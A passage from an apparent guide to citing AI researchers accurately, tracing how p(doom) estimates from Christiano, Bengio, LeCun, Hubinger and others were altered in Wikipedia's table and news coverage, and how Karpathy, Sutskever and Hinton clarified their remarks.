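Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known sceptic in Wikipedia's table, which lists his estimate as less than 0.01 per cent, with the note "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The table cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which gives the number and the comparison as if they were equivalent.

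A comparison between two risks becomes a percentage only when somebody supplies a figure for the other risk. If an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity this century, then LeCun's p(doom) for the century is below 0.0001 per cent, which is a hundredth of the 0.01 per cent in the table. The table doesn't show who chose its figure or what period it covers. PauseAI also lists LeCun with the asteroid comparison, and TechRadar may have found him there. TechRadar's headline figure for another researcher, Roman Yampolskiy, was one he had posted a month earlier with a link to PauseAI's list.

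In Scribner's article, LeCun calls any guess a wild one but says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A compiler who thought nuclear war had a 5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation this century could turn that into "below 5 per cent", which is 500 times the figure from LeCun's asteroid comparison. LeCun may have meant both remarks, since each sets only an upper limit.

People have also credited LeCun with saying that there is no risk at all. A commenter under *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* pointed out that the tweet cited for this didn't even imply it, and asked whether LeCun had anywhere stated a risk below 0.1 per cent. The commenter thought LeCun saw the problem as manageable and believed people could reconsider later if things looked bleak. LeCun had, however, called a very sudden leap in AI's abilities "utterly impossible". The safest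 way to cite him is to quote the comparison without a number.

Bengio's estimate came to be cited without the reasoning behind it. In July 2023 he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he "got around, like, 20 per cent" for the probability of a catastrophic result. According to the article, his inputs included a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50 per cent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale.

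Multiplying the two inputs gives more than 25 per cent, which is higher than his answer of 20 per cent. ABC reported that he had used several inputs, so perhaps one that it didn't print lowered the total, or perhaps he was rounding loosely. Either way, the inputs are more useful to a reader than the total alone, because a reader can't adjust the total without them. Someone who now thinks human-level AI has a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a decade can replace the first input and leave the rest alone, which raises the result from 20 to 36 per cent.

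In March 2026, Wikipedia's table listed Bengio's p(doom) as 50 per cent and gave the two inputs in a note. Whoever wrote the row had evidently mistaken one of the inputs for his overall estimate. By November the table gave the correct figure of 20 per cent, and the note quoted his sentence as well as the inputs.

### Wikipedia's table

The table improved in other ways between March and November. In March, 5 of its 30 rows had an explanatory note, and none had a date. By November, 13 of the 39 rows had notes and 30 had dates. Both versions included Hinton's two estimates and labelled them correctly.

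The column of percentages still mixes probabilities of different events. According to the notes, one row gives the probability that AI has made humans extinct by 2100, another the probability of extinction within a decade, and a third the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence. The third row is the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50 per cent. The entrepreneur Emad Mostaque is also listed at 50 per cent, but his estimate covers an "undefined time period", according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Christiano's figure is 50 per cent too, but he meant something different from both Irving and Mostaque.

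Some of the percentages replace words that were more informative. Altman's entry is ">0%", with the note "Big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has the same entry with the note "Worth researching really carefully". Almost anyone who accepts that AI could be dangerous would agree that the risk is above zero, so only the notes in these rows are informative.

The dates also need checking, because they don't all record the same thing. LeCun's row gives the date of the TechRadar article rather than the date of his remark. Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, is listed at about 5 to 50 per cent with the date 23 May 2025. The source is a written question-and-answer post on LessWrong from May 2011, and the 2025 date is when a Wikipedia editor looked at it. The row for the investor Marc Andreessen likewise gives the date someone consulted the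 article, three months after it was published.

In Legg's case, the wrong date makes a 14-year-old answer look like a senior executive's current opinion. The video's source list contains a similar mistake. It files a post on X about his figures under "Shane Legg, 2025", although the list also reproduces a post that traces them to 2011. Legg's original answer was also more tentative than the range suggests. Asked about extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

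The row for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, also relies on a written source. In March the table listed his p(doom) as 50 per cent. By November the figure was 10–90 per cent, with a link to a post he wrote in August 2022 and a quotation from it. An editor had consulted the post on 6 October.

In the post, Karnofsky discussed what might happen if transformative AI arrived very soon, in a world much like that of the time. He wrote that he didn't have much sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario "under 10% or over 90%". The correction to 10–90 per cent is therefore a big improvement on 50 per cent, but it gives the range outside which he thought other people were overconfident, and only for that scenario. His own estimate might have been 20 or 80 per cent.

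Leike's row also gives 10–90 per cent. Someone comparing the two rows would see perfect agreement, although Leike had accepted an interviewer's range for a very bad outcome and Karnofsky was criticising overconfidence about a takeover in an imagined near future. Any reader of Karnofsky's text can discover his context within minutes, but to find Leike's they have to go beyond Fast Company and find the interview.

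The table is a good place to find sources, and its notes are worth reading before its numbers. A writer who cites the table itself should give the date they read it, because the figures may change. For example, anyone who copied Bengio's 50 per cent in March copied an error that has since been removed.

### How others reported Hubinger's estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon's warning in a post on X. He put the risk of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Unlike most of the remarks above, this estimate was written, and it specified both an event and a period. It gave only a minimum, since "over 10 per cent" could mean 15 or 50.

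Reporters kept different parts of Hubinger's estimate. Axios's account of the extinction debate included the event, the period, the word "over" and the fact that this was Hubinger's own view. Scribner opened with AI researchers acknowledging a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, which keeps the period but makes the estimate sound much weaker. A CNBC headline kept the "more than 10%" but left out the decade. Wikipedia's table prints ">10%" and gives the event and the period in a note.

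Axios was less careful when it compared the estimate with others. It wrote that influential people had echoed Hubinger's position for years, citing Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent and Amodei's 25 per cent for things going "really, really badly". Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates cover different periods. The Guardian had reported Hinton's range as the chance of extinction within thirty years, while Hubinger's 10 per cent was for ten, so Hinton's looks at least as alarming only when the periods are left out. If the yearly risk were constant, Hinton's range would be only about 3.5 to 7 per cent over ten years, and Hubinger's estimate would be about 27 per cent over thirty. These conversions are crude, because nobody expects the risk to be constant, but they show that Hubinger's estimate may well have been the higher of the two.

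The article's comparison with the risk of flying also treats Hubinger's minimum as if it were his estimate.

These changes occurred even though the estimate was written down. Having it in writing made them easy to detect, because each report could be checked against a short post without searching a recording.

### The dispute over p(doom)

Some of the people most worried about AI want everyone to stop exchanging p(doom) figures. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King argues that the term hides what people disagree about. Three people could give the same low number because one doubts that language models can lead to AGI, another doubts that AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and a third doubts that superintelligence would be hard to align.

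King also thinks the term is unpersuasive. He argues that most people find explicit probabilities strange, so attaching one to a strange claim makes both easy to dismiss. Campaigners warned the public about climate change and nuclear war without centring the discussion on such figures. He would rather describe the exact event to people who understand probability and tell everyone else, in ordinary words, that AI is risky. King calls the essay speculation informed by arguments on Twitter, so his claims about persuasion rest more on experience than on evidence.

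*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* collects Yudkowsky's objections to the figure, which are mostly about how people think. He says a useful estimate has to depend on what people do, and that two people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how the world works. He also argues that forcing a vague intuition into a percentage may distort it, and that most people lack the training to give meaningful percentages. He compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

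Commenters found problems with that question too. One asked whose policy he meant, since a rule for American regulators is very different from an international treaty. Another asked how low the remaining risk would have to be before extinction counted as "prevented", which reintroduces probabilities.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a further worry about single figures in a footnote. Some people think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and others think it can but won't, yet both groups might say 90 per cent. If the public mistakes the second group for the first, the footnote argues, people may give up trying to prevent an avoidable disaster. It also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards.

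The same page prints figures from nine researchers. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because the footnote presents the figures as reports from across the field that there is an emergency, without claiming that they are close to the truth. It adds that even a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. For that purpose, the difference between 20 and 40 per cent hardly matters.

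Defenders of p(doom) argue that words are ambiguous too, since "worried" could describe someone who sees a risk of one in a thousand or someone who expects to die. The LessWrong post that collected Yudkowsky's objections agrees that people fixate on p(doom) too much, but prefers even a wide range to words like "probably", because people don't all mean the same thing by them. One commenter there, who specified the event as an AI takeover, thought it "would be crazy to never give bottom-line estimates" when discussing the risk.

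*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) as a way to start a conversation. If someone at an AI company answers less than 1 per cent, the author concludes that they probably don't know the arguments and explains the situation. If they answer 80 per cent, the author talks about what a person in their position should do. The author's own figure is about 80 per cent, which he or she warns is badly calibrated. The host of Doom Debates defends his regular p(doom) segment in much the same way. More than a third of his guests either object to the idea of such a probability or give one far outside the 10 to 90 per cent range, and he finds that this often explains their views on policy. In one debate he hosted, Max Tegmark put the risk above 90 per cent and Dean Ball put it below 0.1 per cent.

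The difference between Tegmark's and Ball's figures is large enough to hold under almost any definition of doom, so the defenders are right that a rough number can be informative. But they mostly have live conversations in mind, where a listener can ask "Why?" or "What do you mean by doom?" A reader of a table can't ask, and has less reason to suspect that anything is missing because a number looks more exact than "worried". A writer can reasonably cite the figures to show that Tegmark and Ball disagree profoundly, but not to rank two people at 30 and 40 per cent.

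Surveys are better for comparing people, because everyone gets the same question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100 years. According to Wikipedia, the mean was 14.4 per cent and the median 5 per cent. The mean is nearly three times the median because some respondents gave very high answers, so a writer who cites only one should say which.

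A table of volunteered figures also leaves out people who decline to give a number. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he declined because he wasn't particularly confident in his answer. He added that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. If the least certain people are the most likely to refuse, the table makes the field look more confident than it is. A compiler could partly correct this by listing refusals and their reasons alongside the numbers.

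## One estimate traced from podcast to encyclopedia: Paul Christiano's 50 per cent

In March 2026, Wikipedia's p(doom) table listed Paul Christiano at 50 per cent without an explanatory note. The only source was an article in The Independent about a podcast interview from April 2023. Christiano had given estimates for two different events in that interview, and he published a written explanation of his views before the article came out.

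### The Bankless interview

Christiano ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before leaving in 2021. By 2023 he was running the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group. Two months after the Yudkowsky interview, the hosts of Bankless, David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams, invited him on to discuss the same subject.

The episode came out in two lengths. The version on the show's own page, Bankless' *168* (2023), is dated 22 April and runs 1:57:02. The free audio version followed on 24 April and runs about an hour and 50 minutes. Bankless lists a chapter in the free version at 1:55:50, after the recording ends, so the chapter times must belong to the longer version. There, "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" starts at 9:20 and lasts about two minutes. The passage may come earlier in the free version. A LessWrong link post, *Interview with Paul Christiano*, has the same chapter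 times, so it is the same interview under a different title.

The fullest printed extract is in Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023). The hosts asked how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was. Christiano answered that there was maybe "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", with many or most humans dead.

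He then explained how he differed from Yudkowsky, who expected an extremely fast transformation once somebody developed advanced AI. Christiano imagined a transition of about a year, with change speeding up throughout. In that case, he said, many things may feel like AI problems because they happen very soon after people build AI. Overall, he said, "maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

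"More up to" only makes sense as a comparison with the 10 to 20 per cent he had just given. He seems to have been widening the estimate to cover not just a takeover that kills most people but any disaster that happens while the world is changing very fast, such as a war fought with new weapons.

The hosts apparently took the lower figure as Christiano's answer. Hoffman promoted the episode in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, where he reported a 10 to 20 per cent chance that misaligned AI would lead to catastrophe for the human race. He didn't mention the 50 per cent figure, although he had heard the whole conversation.

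### Headlines of 20 and 50 per cent

The story reached the wider press on 3 May, when The Independent published Cuthbertson (2023), *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, just before 6 a.m. British time. Business Insider's Indian edition ran its article about seven hours later. That evening Fortune published Bove (2023), *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* of a takeover. Al-Sibai's headline at the technology site Futurism, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the top of that range. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* credited Business Insider and again gave the figure as 50 per cent.

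| Article | Figure in headline | Figures in the text, in order | Change most likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuthbertson | 50% | 50-50 only | No sign that Christiano gave a lower figure |
| Business Insider | 50% | 10–20%, then 50-50 | Headline omits human-level AI |
| Bove | 10 to 20% | 50-50, then 10–20% | "More up to" has nothing to refer to |
| Al-Sibai | 20% | 10–20%, then 50-50 | "Human level" becomes "human sentience" |
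| TechRadar | 50% | 50-50, then 10–20% | Takeover happens "eventually" |

Bove printed the two sentences with only "Christiano said" between them, and probably reversed their spoken order. A reader would take the second figure for part of the first, or wonder why Christiano had changed his mind within seconds.

The reporters' quotations also differ in small words. Bove left out "something like" before the 10 to 20 per cent, and Cuthbertson left out a "sort of" that Business Insider kept. These differences don't change the meaning much, but the exact words can only be confirmed from the recording.

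Business Insider and Al-Sibai both print "[with] many [or] most humans dead", adding the same two words in brackets. Two people transcribing the podcast separately would be unlikely to make identical additions, so one probably copied the other or both used a third text. Bove has "[with] many, most humans dead", which may be closer to what Christiano said.

Calling Christiano a "ChatGPT creator" made the warning more striking. He had left OpenAI the year before ChatGPT came out, but the description has some basis because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Bankless may also have contributed to the phrase by accident, since its episode page describes his old employer as "OpenAI, the creators of ChatGPT", which a hasty reader could apply to him.

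### What Christiano wrote

On 27 April 2023, Christiano published "My views on 'doom'" on LessWrong and on his blog. In a comment under the post, he said he had written it largely because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen some people misinterpret them. He didn't name the podcast, but Bankless had released the free version of its interview with him three days earlier.

Christiano began with two distinctions that he thought people missed. Humanity can have a bad future without dying out, for instance if AI systems take over but let people live. People might also die soon after building AI without AI killing them, because AI and other technologies speed up change and something else goes wrong. By "AI takeover" he meant that AI systems govern the world and people failed to build ones that share human values or care much about helping. He thought this would probably be bad, but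 not necessarily terrible.

His estimates come in three groups. "Powerful AI" here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build; 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
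| Humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other ways |

The "other ways" include people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. In the table, 15 per cent appears twice, for different events.

The groups overlap, so adding the three totals to get 88 per cent would count many futures more than once. The 11 per cent in which a takeover kills most people belongs to both of the first two groups. Subtracting it once gives the chance of a takeover, mass death or both, and adding the other ways gives the third total:

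22 + 20 − 11 = 31

31 + 15 = 46

The spoken "50/50" is very close to the 46 per cent. Both figures concern the period just after people build very capable AI, and both seem to include disasters without a takeover. But a takeover accounts for only 22 of the 46 points, and in 26 of them most people are still alive ten years later. Readers of a headline about AI ending in doom are unlikely to guess that. The spoken 10 to 20 per cent is closest in meaning to the 11 per cent for a takeover that kills most people.

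Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", which means that even the first digit is doubtful. He said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. Only the 15 per cent for takeover by systems that humans build was related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

In replies to readers, Christiano explained that "most humans" meant more than half. He called the figures "all-things-considered estimates", meaning that they allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, not that they took other people's opinions into account. A compiler who applied that label to both his figures and Hinton's would be using it in two different senses.

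In another reply, Christiano first put the chance of a takeover at 50 per cent if nobody made any policy effort to avoid one. He then said this was closer to his estimate for systems built by humans, compared with 15 per cent in the real world. Someone looking for written support for the headline could mistake this 50 per cent for it, although the figure assumes that nobody makes a policy effort to avoid a takeover.

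In an older interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that alignment was "like 10% doominess". As on AXRP, he meant how much worse the future would be in expectation, and he said he had made the number up. Either a 10 per cent chance of losing everything or a 20 per cent chance of losing half would fit. Comparing this figure with the 50 per cent from 2023 wouldn't show that he had become five times as worried.

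### Six days before the headlines

Christiano published the post six days before the articles of 3 May, to correct earlier misreadings. The reporters could have used his explanation, but none of the five articles mentions it. Business Insider asked him for comment outside working hours and published without an answer. Bove quoted a question-and-answer session about leaving OpenAI that Christiano had held on LessWrong, the forum where the post had appeared the week before.

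Misdating the interview could hide this order. Bove correctly placed it "last week", but Al-Sibai wrote "earlier this week" in an article that apparently dates from early May. A reader who relied on her timing would conclude that Christiano wrote the post before the interview, and might not realise that the post explained what he had said there.

An editor consulted The Independent's article on 19 June 2024, according to the access date in Wikipedia's reference. In March 2026 the row still cited nothing else. By November it had a note and a link to Christiano's post, with an access date of 7 October 2026. That is the day after an editor consulted Karnofsky's post for another row, so the same person may have been checking several entries. Editors type access dates themselves, and only the article's page history can confirm the day of the change. If the date is right, the post was added to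 the table almost three and a half years after Christiano published it.

The new note is a great improvement. It explains that the 50 per cent is the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and adds estimates of about 20 per cent each for extinction and takeover, which partly overlap. Rounding 46 to 50 and 22 to 20 is consistent with Christiano's warning about precision. But his 20 per cent was for the death of most humans, not all of them, a difference he admitted in a comment that he had been imprecise about. The row still has the date of the newspaper article, 3 May 2023, instead of the date of the interview or the post.

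### New estimates from rough figures

Readers soon turned the post into charts. One made a spreadsheet with a row for every percentage point, and another drew a flow diagram. The charts make the overlaps much easier to see, but showing the numbers to the nearest percentage point makes them look far more exact than Christiano said they were.

A later commenter on LessWrong used them to criticise Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. On Doom Debates, Buterin had put his p(doom) at about 12 per cent and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9 per cent or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore made up at least 9/12, or 75 per cent, of his doom. The commenter thought this was too high and calculated a comparable figure for Christiano:

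20 / 46 = 43 per cent

The commenter multiplied this by a guess of 70 per cent, because the death of most people isn't extinction, and concluded that Christiano's figure was probably below 30 per cent. Christiano never gave that estimate himself. His ten years start when somebody builds powerful AI, not in 2023, so an estimate for "by 2050" also depends on a forecast of when that happens. The commenter recognised this and noted that the figure would be lower still if powerful AI arrived late.

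The division also exaggerates the precision of the numbers. If the 46 moved between 33 and 66, as Christiano said his answers might, the result would range from 30 to 61 per cent even with the 20 held fixed. If the 20 rose to 30 while the 46 fell to 33, the result would be 91 per cent. The post supports the broad point that Christiano expected many bad futures in which most people survive, but not a precise comparison with Buterin.

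In another calculation, the commenter noted that Christiano's 11 per cent covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while his 22 per cent for takeover has no time limit. Dividing 11 by 22 suggests that half of takeovers kill most people. If later deaths added three points, the share would be 14/22, or 64 per cent. The logic is sound, but Christiano had already told another reader that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two periods.

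### The coin flip of 2026

Christiano's more recent estimates cover much shorter periods. When he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He again warned that the numbers conveyed his beliefs and didn't come from a precise model.

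In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, and a second 50 per cent estimate began to circulate. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped they would do better. In his introduction to the lectures, Wiblin described the risk as perhaps as high as 50 per cent without significant additional precautions. His wording makes the condition sound more like the present course than a deliberate rush.

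Wilkins (2026), in Futurism's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, left Christiano's condition out of the opening sentence, writing that a coin toss might be "the best odds we get" for averting a takeover over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the most reckless approach, so Wilkins presented something near his worst case as the best case. The condition appears further down the article, in a quotation credited to Gizmodo. Lack of space hardly justifies the omission, since the blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, kept the condition in a one-sentence summary by writing "If we press ahead as fast as we can".

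On Patel's podcast that month, Christiano said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, included the full comparison in the article but not in the headline. The headline's "about 10%" is more precise than Christiano's remark. Even his September estimate of 4 per cent would fit the remark, since 4 is proportionally closer to 10 than to 1 (10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1). His estimate had probably still risen, because he also said that the risk would be significantly above 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions.

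### The most damaging step

Christiano caused some of the trouble himself by using "doom" for a wider set of disasters than the hosts had asked about. Only listeners who had followed the previous minute could tell. Wikipedia's editors then gave the number for at least two years without saying what event it referred to or what condition it depended on.

But The Independent's article did the most damage. Cuthbertson left out the 10 to 20 per cent, which was Christiano's answer to the question, and presented the 50 per cent as the chance that AI "ends in 'doom'". Business Insider's headline was just as bad, but the lower estimate appeared directly below it. A Wikipedia editor who followed the link to The Independent and read the whole article would have had no reason to suspect that a second number existed. The mistake was also harder to notice than an invented number would have been, because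 Christiano did hold an estimate close to 50 per cent.

A faithful citation needs both figures and their events:

In an April 2023 interview on Bankless, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and the chance of "doom" of any kind shortly after human-level AI at about 50 per cent. His post of 27 April suggests that the 50 per cent figure includes futures where most people survive.

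## When speakers correct, clarify or deny what they said

Christiano explained his two estimates in writing before headlines mixed them up. Most speakers respond only after a remark has spread, and a few deny having made it. The effect on the citation depends on whether the speaker disputes the words, their meaning or the belief behind them.

### Four kinds of later statement

Suppose a podcast host describes a plan to let AI systems design their successors without any checks, and a researcher replies, "We don't survive that." A news site runs the headline "Humanity won't survive AI, says researcher". A week later she posts one of these responses:

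| Kind | Her response | What to check | What to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | "I said we *might* not survive that" | The recording | The corrected words |
| Misunderstanding | "I meant the plan the host had just described" | The question and the minutes around the answer | The same words, with the context restored |
| Change of mind | "I thought so in March, but the new results have made me more hopeful" | Her earlier and later statements, and the reason she gives | Both views, each with its date |
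| Retreat under pressure | "I have every confidence in the industry's safety work" | Whether she answers her own earlier point, and what happened in between | The original words, then the later statement |

If there is a recording, it settles whether a speaker said "might", even if she remembers otherwise. She has much more authority over what she meant, though her explanation still has to fit her words and the question she was answering. Her latest statement is normally the best evidence of what she believes now.

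A change of mind is easy to recognise when the speaker announces it. Otherwise, to identify one, a writer needs two dated statements that conflict about the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions, and few pairs of p(doom) figures meet those requirements.

A retreat under pressure is the hardest kind of revision to identify, because speakers usually say they were misunderstood. A writer has reason to suspect one if the new statement contradicts the recording, gives no reason and follows a complaint from somebody with power over the speaker. But people also sincerely regret careless remarks. Schmidt withdrew his comment about Google only after the video had spread, which fits either explanation. In such cases a writer can report the order of events without guessing at the motive.

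A speaker's own description of a correction isn't always reliable. Hamilton said he misspoke about the drone, while an Air Force spokesperson suggested that others had taken him out of context. A better test of a claimed misunderstanding is whether anyone understood the remark as intended before the speaker explained it.

### Where to look for a correction

Four searches will find most corrections:

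1. Read the speaker's social media posts for the week after the recording came out, including replies to other people. If the remark made news later, read the week after the headlines too.
2. Search the speaker's own site for the subject as well as the name of the show. A speaker may explain a remark without mentioning where they made it, as Christiano did.
3. Look for later interviews in which someone brings the remark up. The speaker's name and a distinctive phrase from the original make a good search.
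4. Check the transcript page for notes and comments, and the news reports for updates. An update may be at the top or the bottom of an article.

Finding no correction, clarification or denial doesn't show that the speaker accepts the report. Busy people ignore most of what others write about them, and some never see it.

### Karpathy's ten years

Some listeners took Patel's October 2025 interview with Karpathy as terrible news for AI companies. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) quoted the head of a prediction-markets company, who wrote that if the interview didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. Near the top of the article, Karpathy says the models "are not there" and that the industry is pretending its work is amazing when it's "slop".

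The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, places the "slop" remark in a discussion of vibe coding, or describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. Karpathy had just explained that models were little help with nanochat, his minimal 8,000-line version of ChatGPT. He was mainly criticising claims about AI-written code, but in the Fortune article he seems to be judging progress towards AGI. Further down the article, Roytburg does quote him saying "The models are amazing."

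Karpathy had posted a long follow-up on X by the time the article came out, four days after the interview. In the passage thezvi quotes, Karpathy calls his timelines "about 5-10X pessimistic" compared with what people hear at AI house parties in San Francisco or read on their Twitter feeds, but "still quite optimistic" compared with those of a growing number of AI deniers and sceptics. According to Roytburg, Karpathy also wrote that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI".

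The follow-up was a clarification, because his estimate stayed at about ten years and he only explained what he was comparing it with. The balance was also audible in the interview. Understanding AI described "a palpable frustration with both extremes in the AI debate" there, though its writer may have read the post by then.

Roytburg passed on part of the clarification but changed the comparison. In the article, Karpathy calls his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with "many public predictions", and Roytburg doesn't tell readers that the phrase comes from the post. The original comparison was with party guests, and thezvi invited readers to do the arithmetic on it. If ten years is five to ten times as long as the guests expect, they expect AGI in one or two years. But one of Roytburg's examples of a public prediction, from Altman, was for 2030, which was four or five years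 away, so Karpathy's estimate was only about twice as long. Roytburg also wrote that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least" a decade away, which turns a rough estimate into a minimum.

The post is a better source than the interview for Karpathy's view of AGI, because in the interview he gave the figure of a decade for agents, while in the post he himself applied it to AGI.

Willison (2025) added a link to the post at the end of *AGI is still a decade away*, his blog entry on the interview. He had also noticed that he and Karpathy meant different things by "agents". Willison had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, but he meant coding programs that run tools in a loop, which already existed. He agreed that agents able to replace a person wouldn't arrive that year. Readers who saw only the slogans "the year of agents" and "a decade" would have thought he and Karpathy disagreed much more than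 they did.

None of this shows what Karpathy thinks now. In June 2026 Willison quoted him on Claude Fable 5, a model that didn't exist when Patel interviewed him. That comment is a good reason to look for a revised forecast before writing that Karpathy "expects" AGI in the 2030s, though it isn't a revised forecast itself.

### Did Sutskever walk anything back?

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which does research and sells no product. In an interview Patel published on 25 November 2025, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved AI mainly by adding data and computing power. He thought they would now need new ideas. With 100 times the scale, he said, things would be "different, for sure", but he didn't think everything would be transformed.

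About 45 minutes later, he predicted that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". In the next sentence he said they would continue to improve but would not be "it", meaning the kind of powerful system that nobody yet knows how to build.

By 28 November Sutskever had written on X that one of his points hadn't come across. He said that scaling would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. That day an editor added an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). According to the update, Sutskever "walks back his comments about the end of scaling", and in the next sentence he "clarifies" them. These descriptions conflict, because walking back a claim means giving it up, while clarifying implies that he never made the claim people heard.

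The interview mostly supports the word "clarifies". Sutskever had told Patel that the methods would continue to improve, and at least one listener understood him before he explained. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarised him on the day of release as saying that another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. After reading the post on X, the writer replied, "That did come across to me".

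"It won't stall" is harder to reconcile with the interview. Patel asked Sutskever to imagine a few more years in which other companies continued with the current approach and "it stalls out". Sutskever then used the phrase himself, saying that even with stalling out the companies could earn stupendous revenue. The host introduced the idea of a stall, as with Leike's range, but listeners had some reason to think that Sutskever accepted it. On this point his post corrected his own loose wording as well as other people's understanding.

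He probably wasn't backing down because of commercial pressure. His company had raised $3 billion to try a different approach, so he had little to gain from saying his rivals' methods would keep working.

Anyone who wants to study his exact wording needs the recording. In the sponsor notes for this episode, Patel says he has a new transcription tool because he wants transcripts "reworded to read like essays". An editor or program doing that might well smooth out the awkward transition between "peter out" and "continue to improve".

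Later summaries often gave the stronger version. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, from December, summarizes this passage as saying that current methods will "soon" peter out. The word "soon" isn't in the transcript, and the summary leaves out the continued improvement. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*, from the end of that month, still began its account of his view with the claim that the age of scaling is over.

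Reports of a correction can also introduce errors. Blockchain.News' *AI Scaling Trends* (2025) summarised Sutskever's post within days but dated it to November 2023, two years too early. The date can't be right because the same sentence places him at Safe Superintelligence, which he founded only after leaving OpenAI in 2024. A reader who believed the date would not realise that he was correcting an impression left by the interview.

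Sutskever also described a change of mind in the interview. Safe Superintelligence had planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products along the way. He told Patel that over the previous year he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find powerful AI so hard to imagine that they need to see it. He added that this might affect his company's plans. A writer can still cite his earlier position, with its date, and add that he had moved away from it by November 2025.

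### Why Hinton left Google

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton replied on Twitter the same day that the reporter, Cade Metz, had implied he left to criticise Google. He said he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

Hinton objected to an implication and didn't claim that Metz had misquoted him. His own explanation was close to the reason the newspaper had printed, but a reader could easily take "speak freely" to mean that Google had been silencing him, and he wanted to rule that out.

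Hinton gave a fuller account in 2025, when an interviewer said he had left Google to speak freely. In the transcript in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he says he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. "I didn't leave Google just to speak freely," he says, but he timed his departure so he could talk to the New York Times on 1 May.

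His tweet, read alone, gives speaking out as his reason for leaving, but in his later account, speaking out determined only when he left. He had already told the BBC in May 2023 that he was 75 and it was time to retire, which suggests that he didn't tidy up the story over the next two years. The two accounts therefore differ mainly in emphasis, and the tweet was too short to include everything.

Only Hinton knows how much each of his reasons for leaving Google mattered, so a writer should avoid "quit in protest" and cite him as the source for any motive. A writer could accurately say that he retired from Google at 75 and, by his own account, timed his departure so that he could warn the public about AI.

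### Hinton and the radiologists

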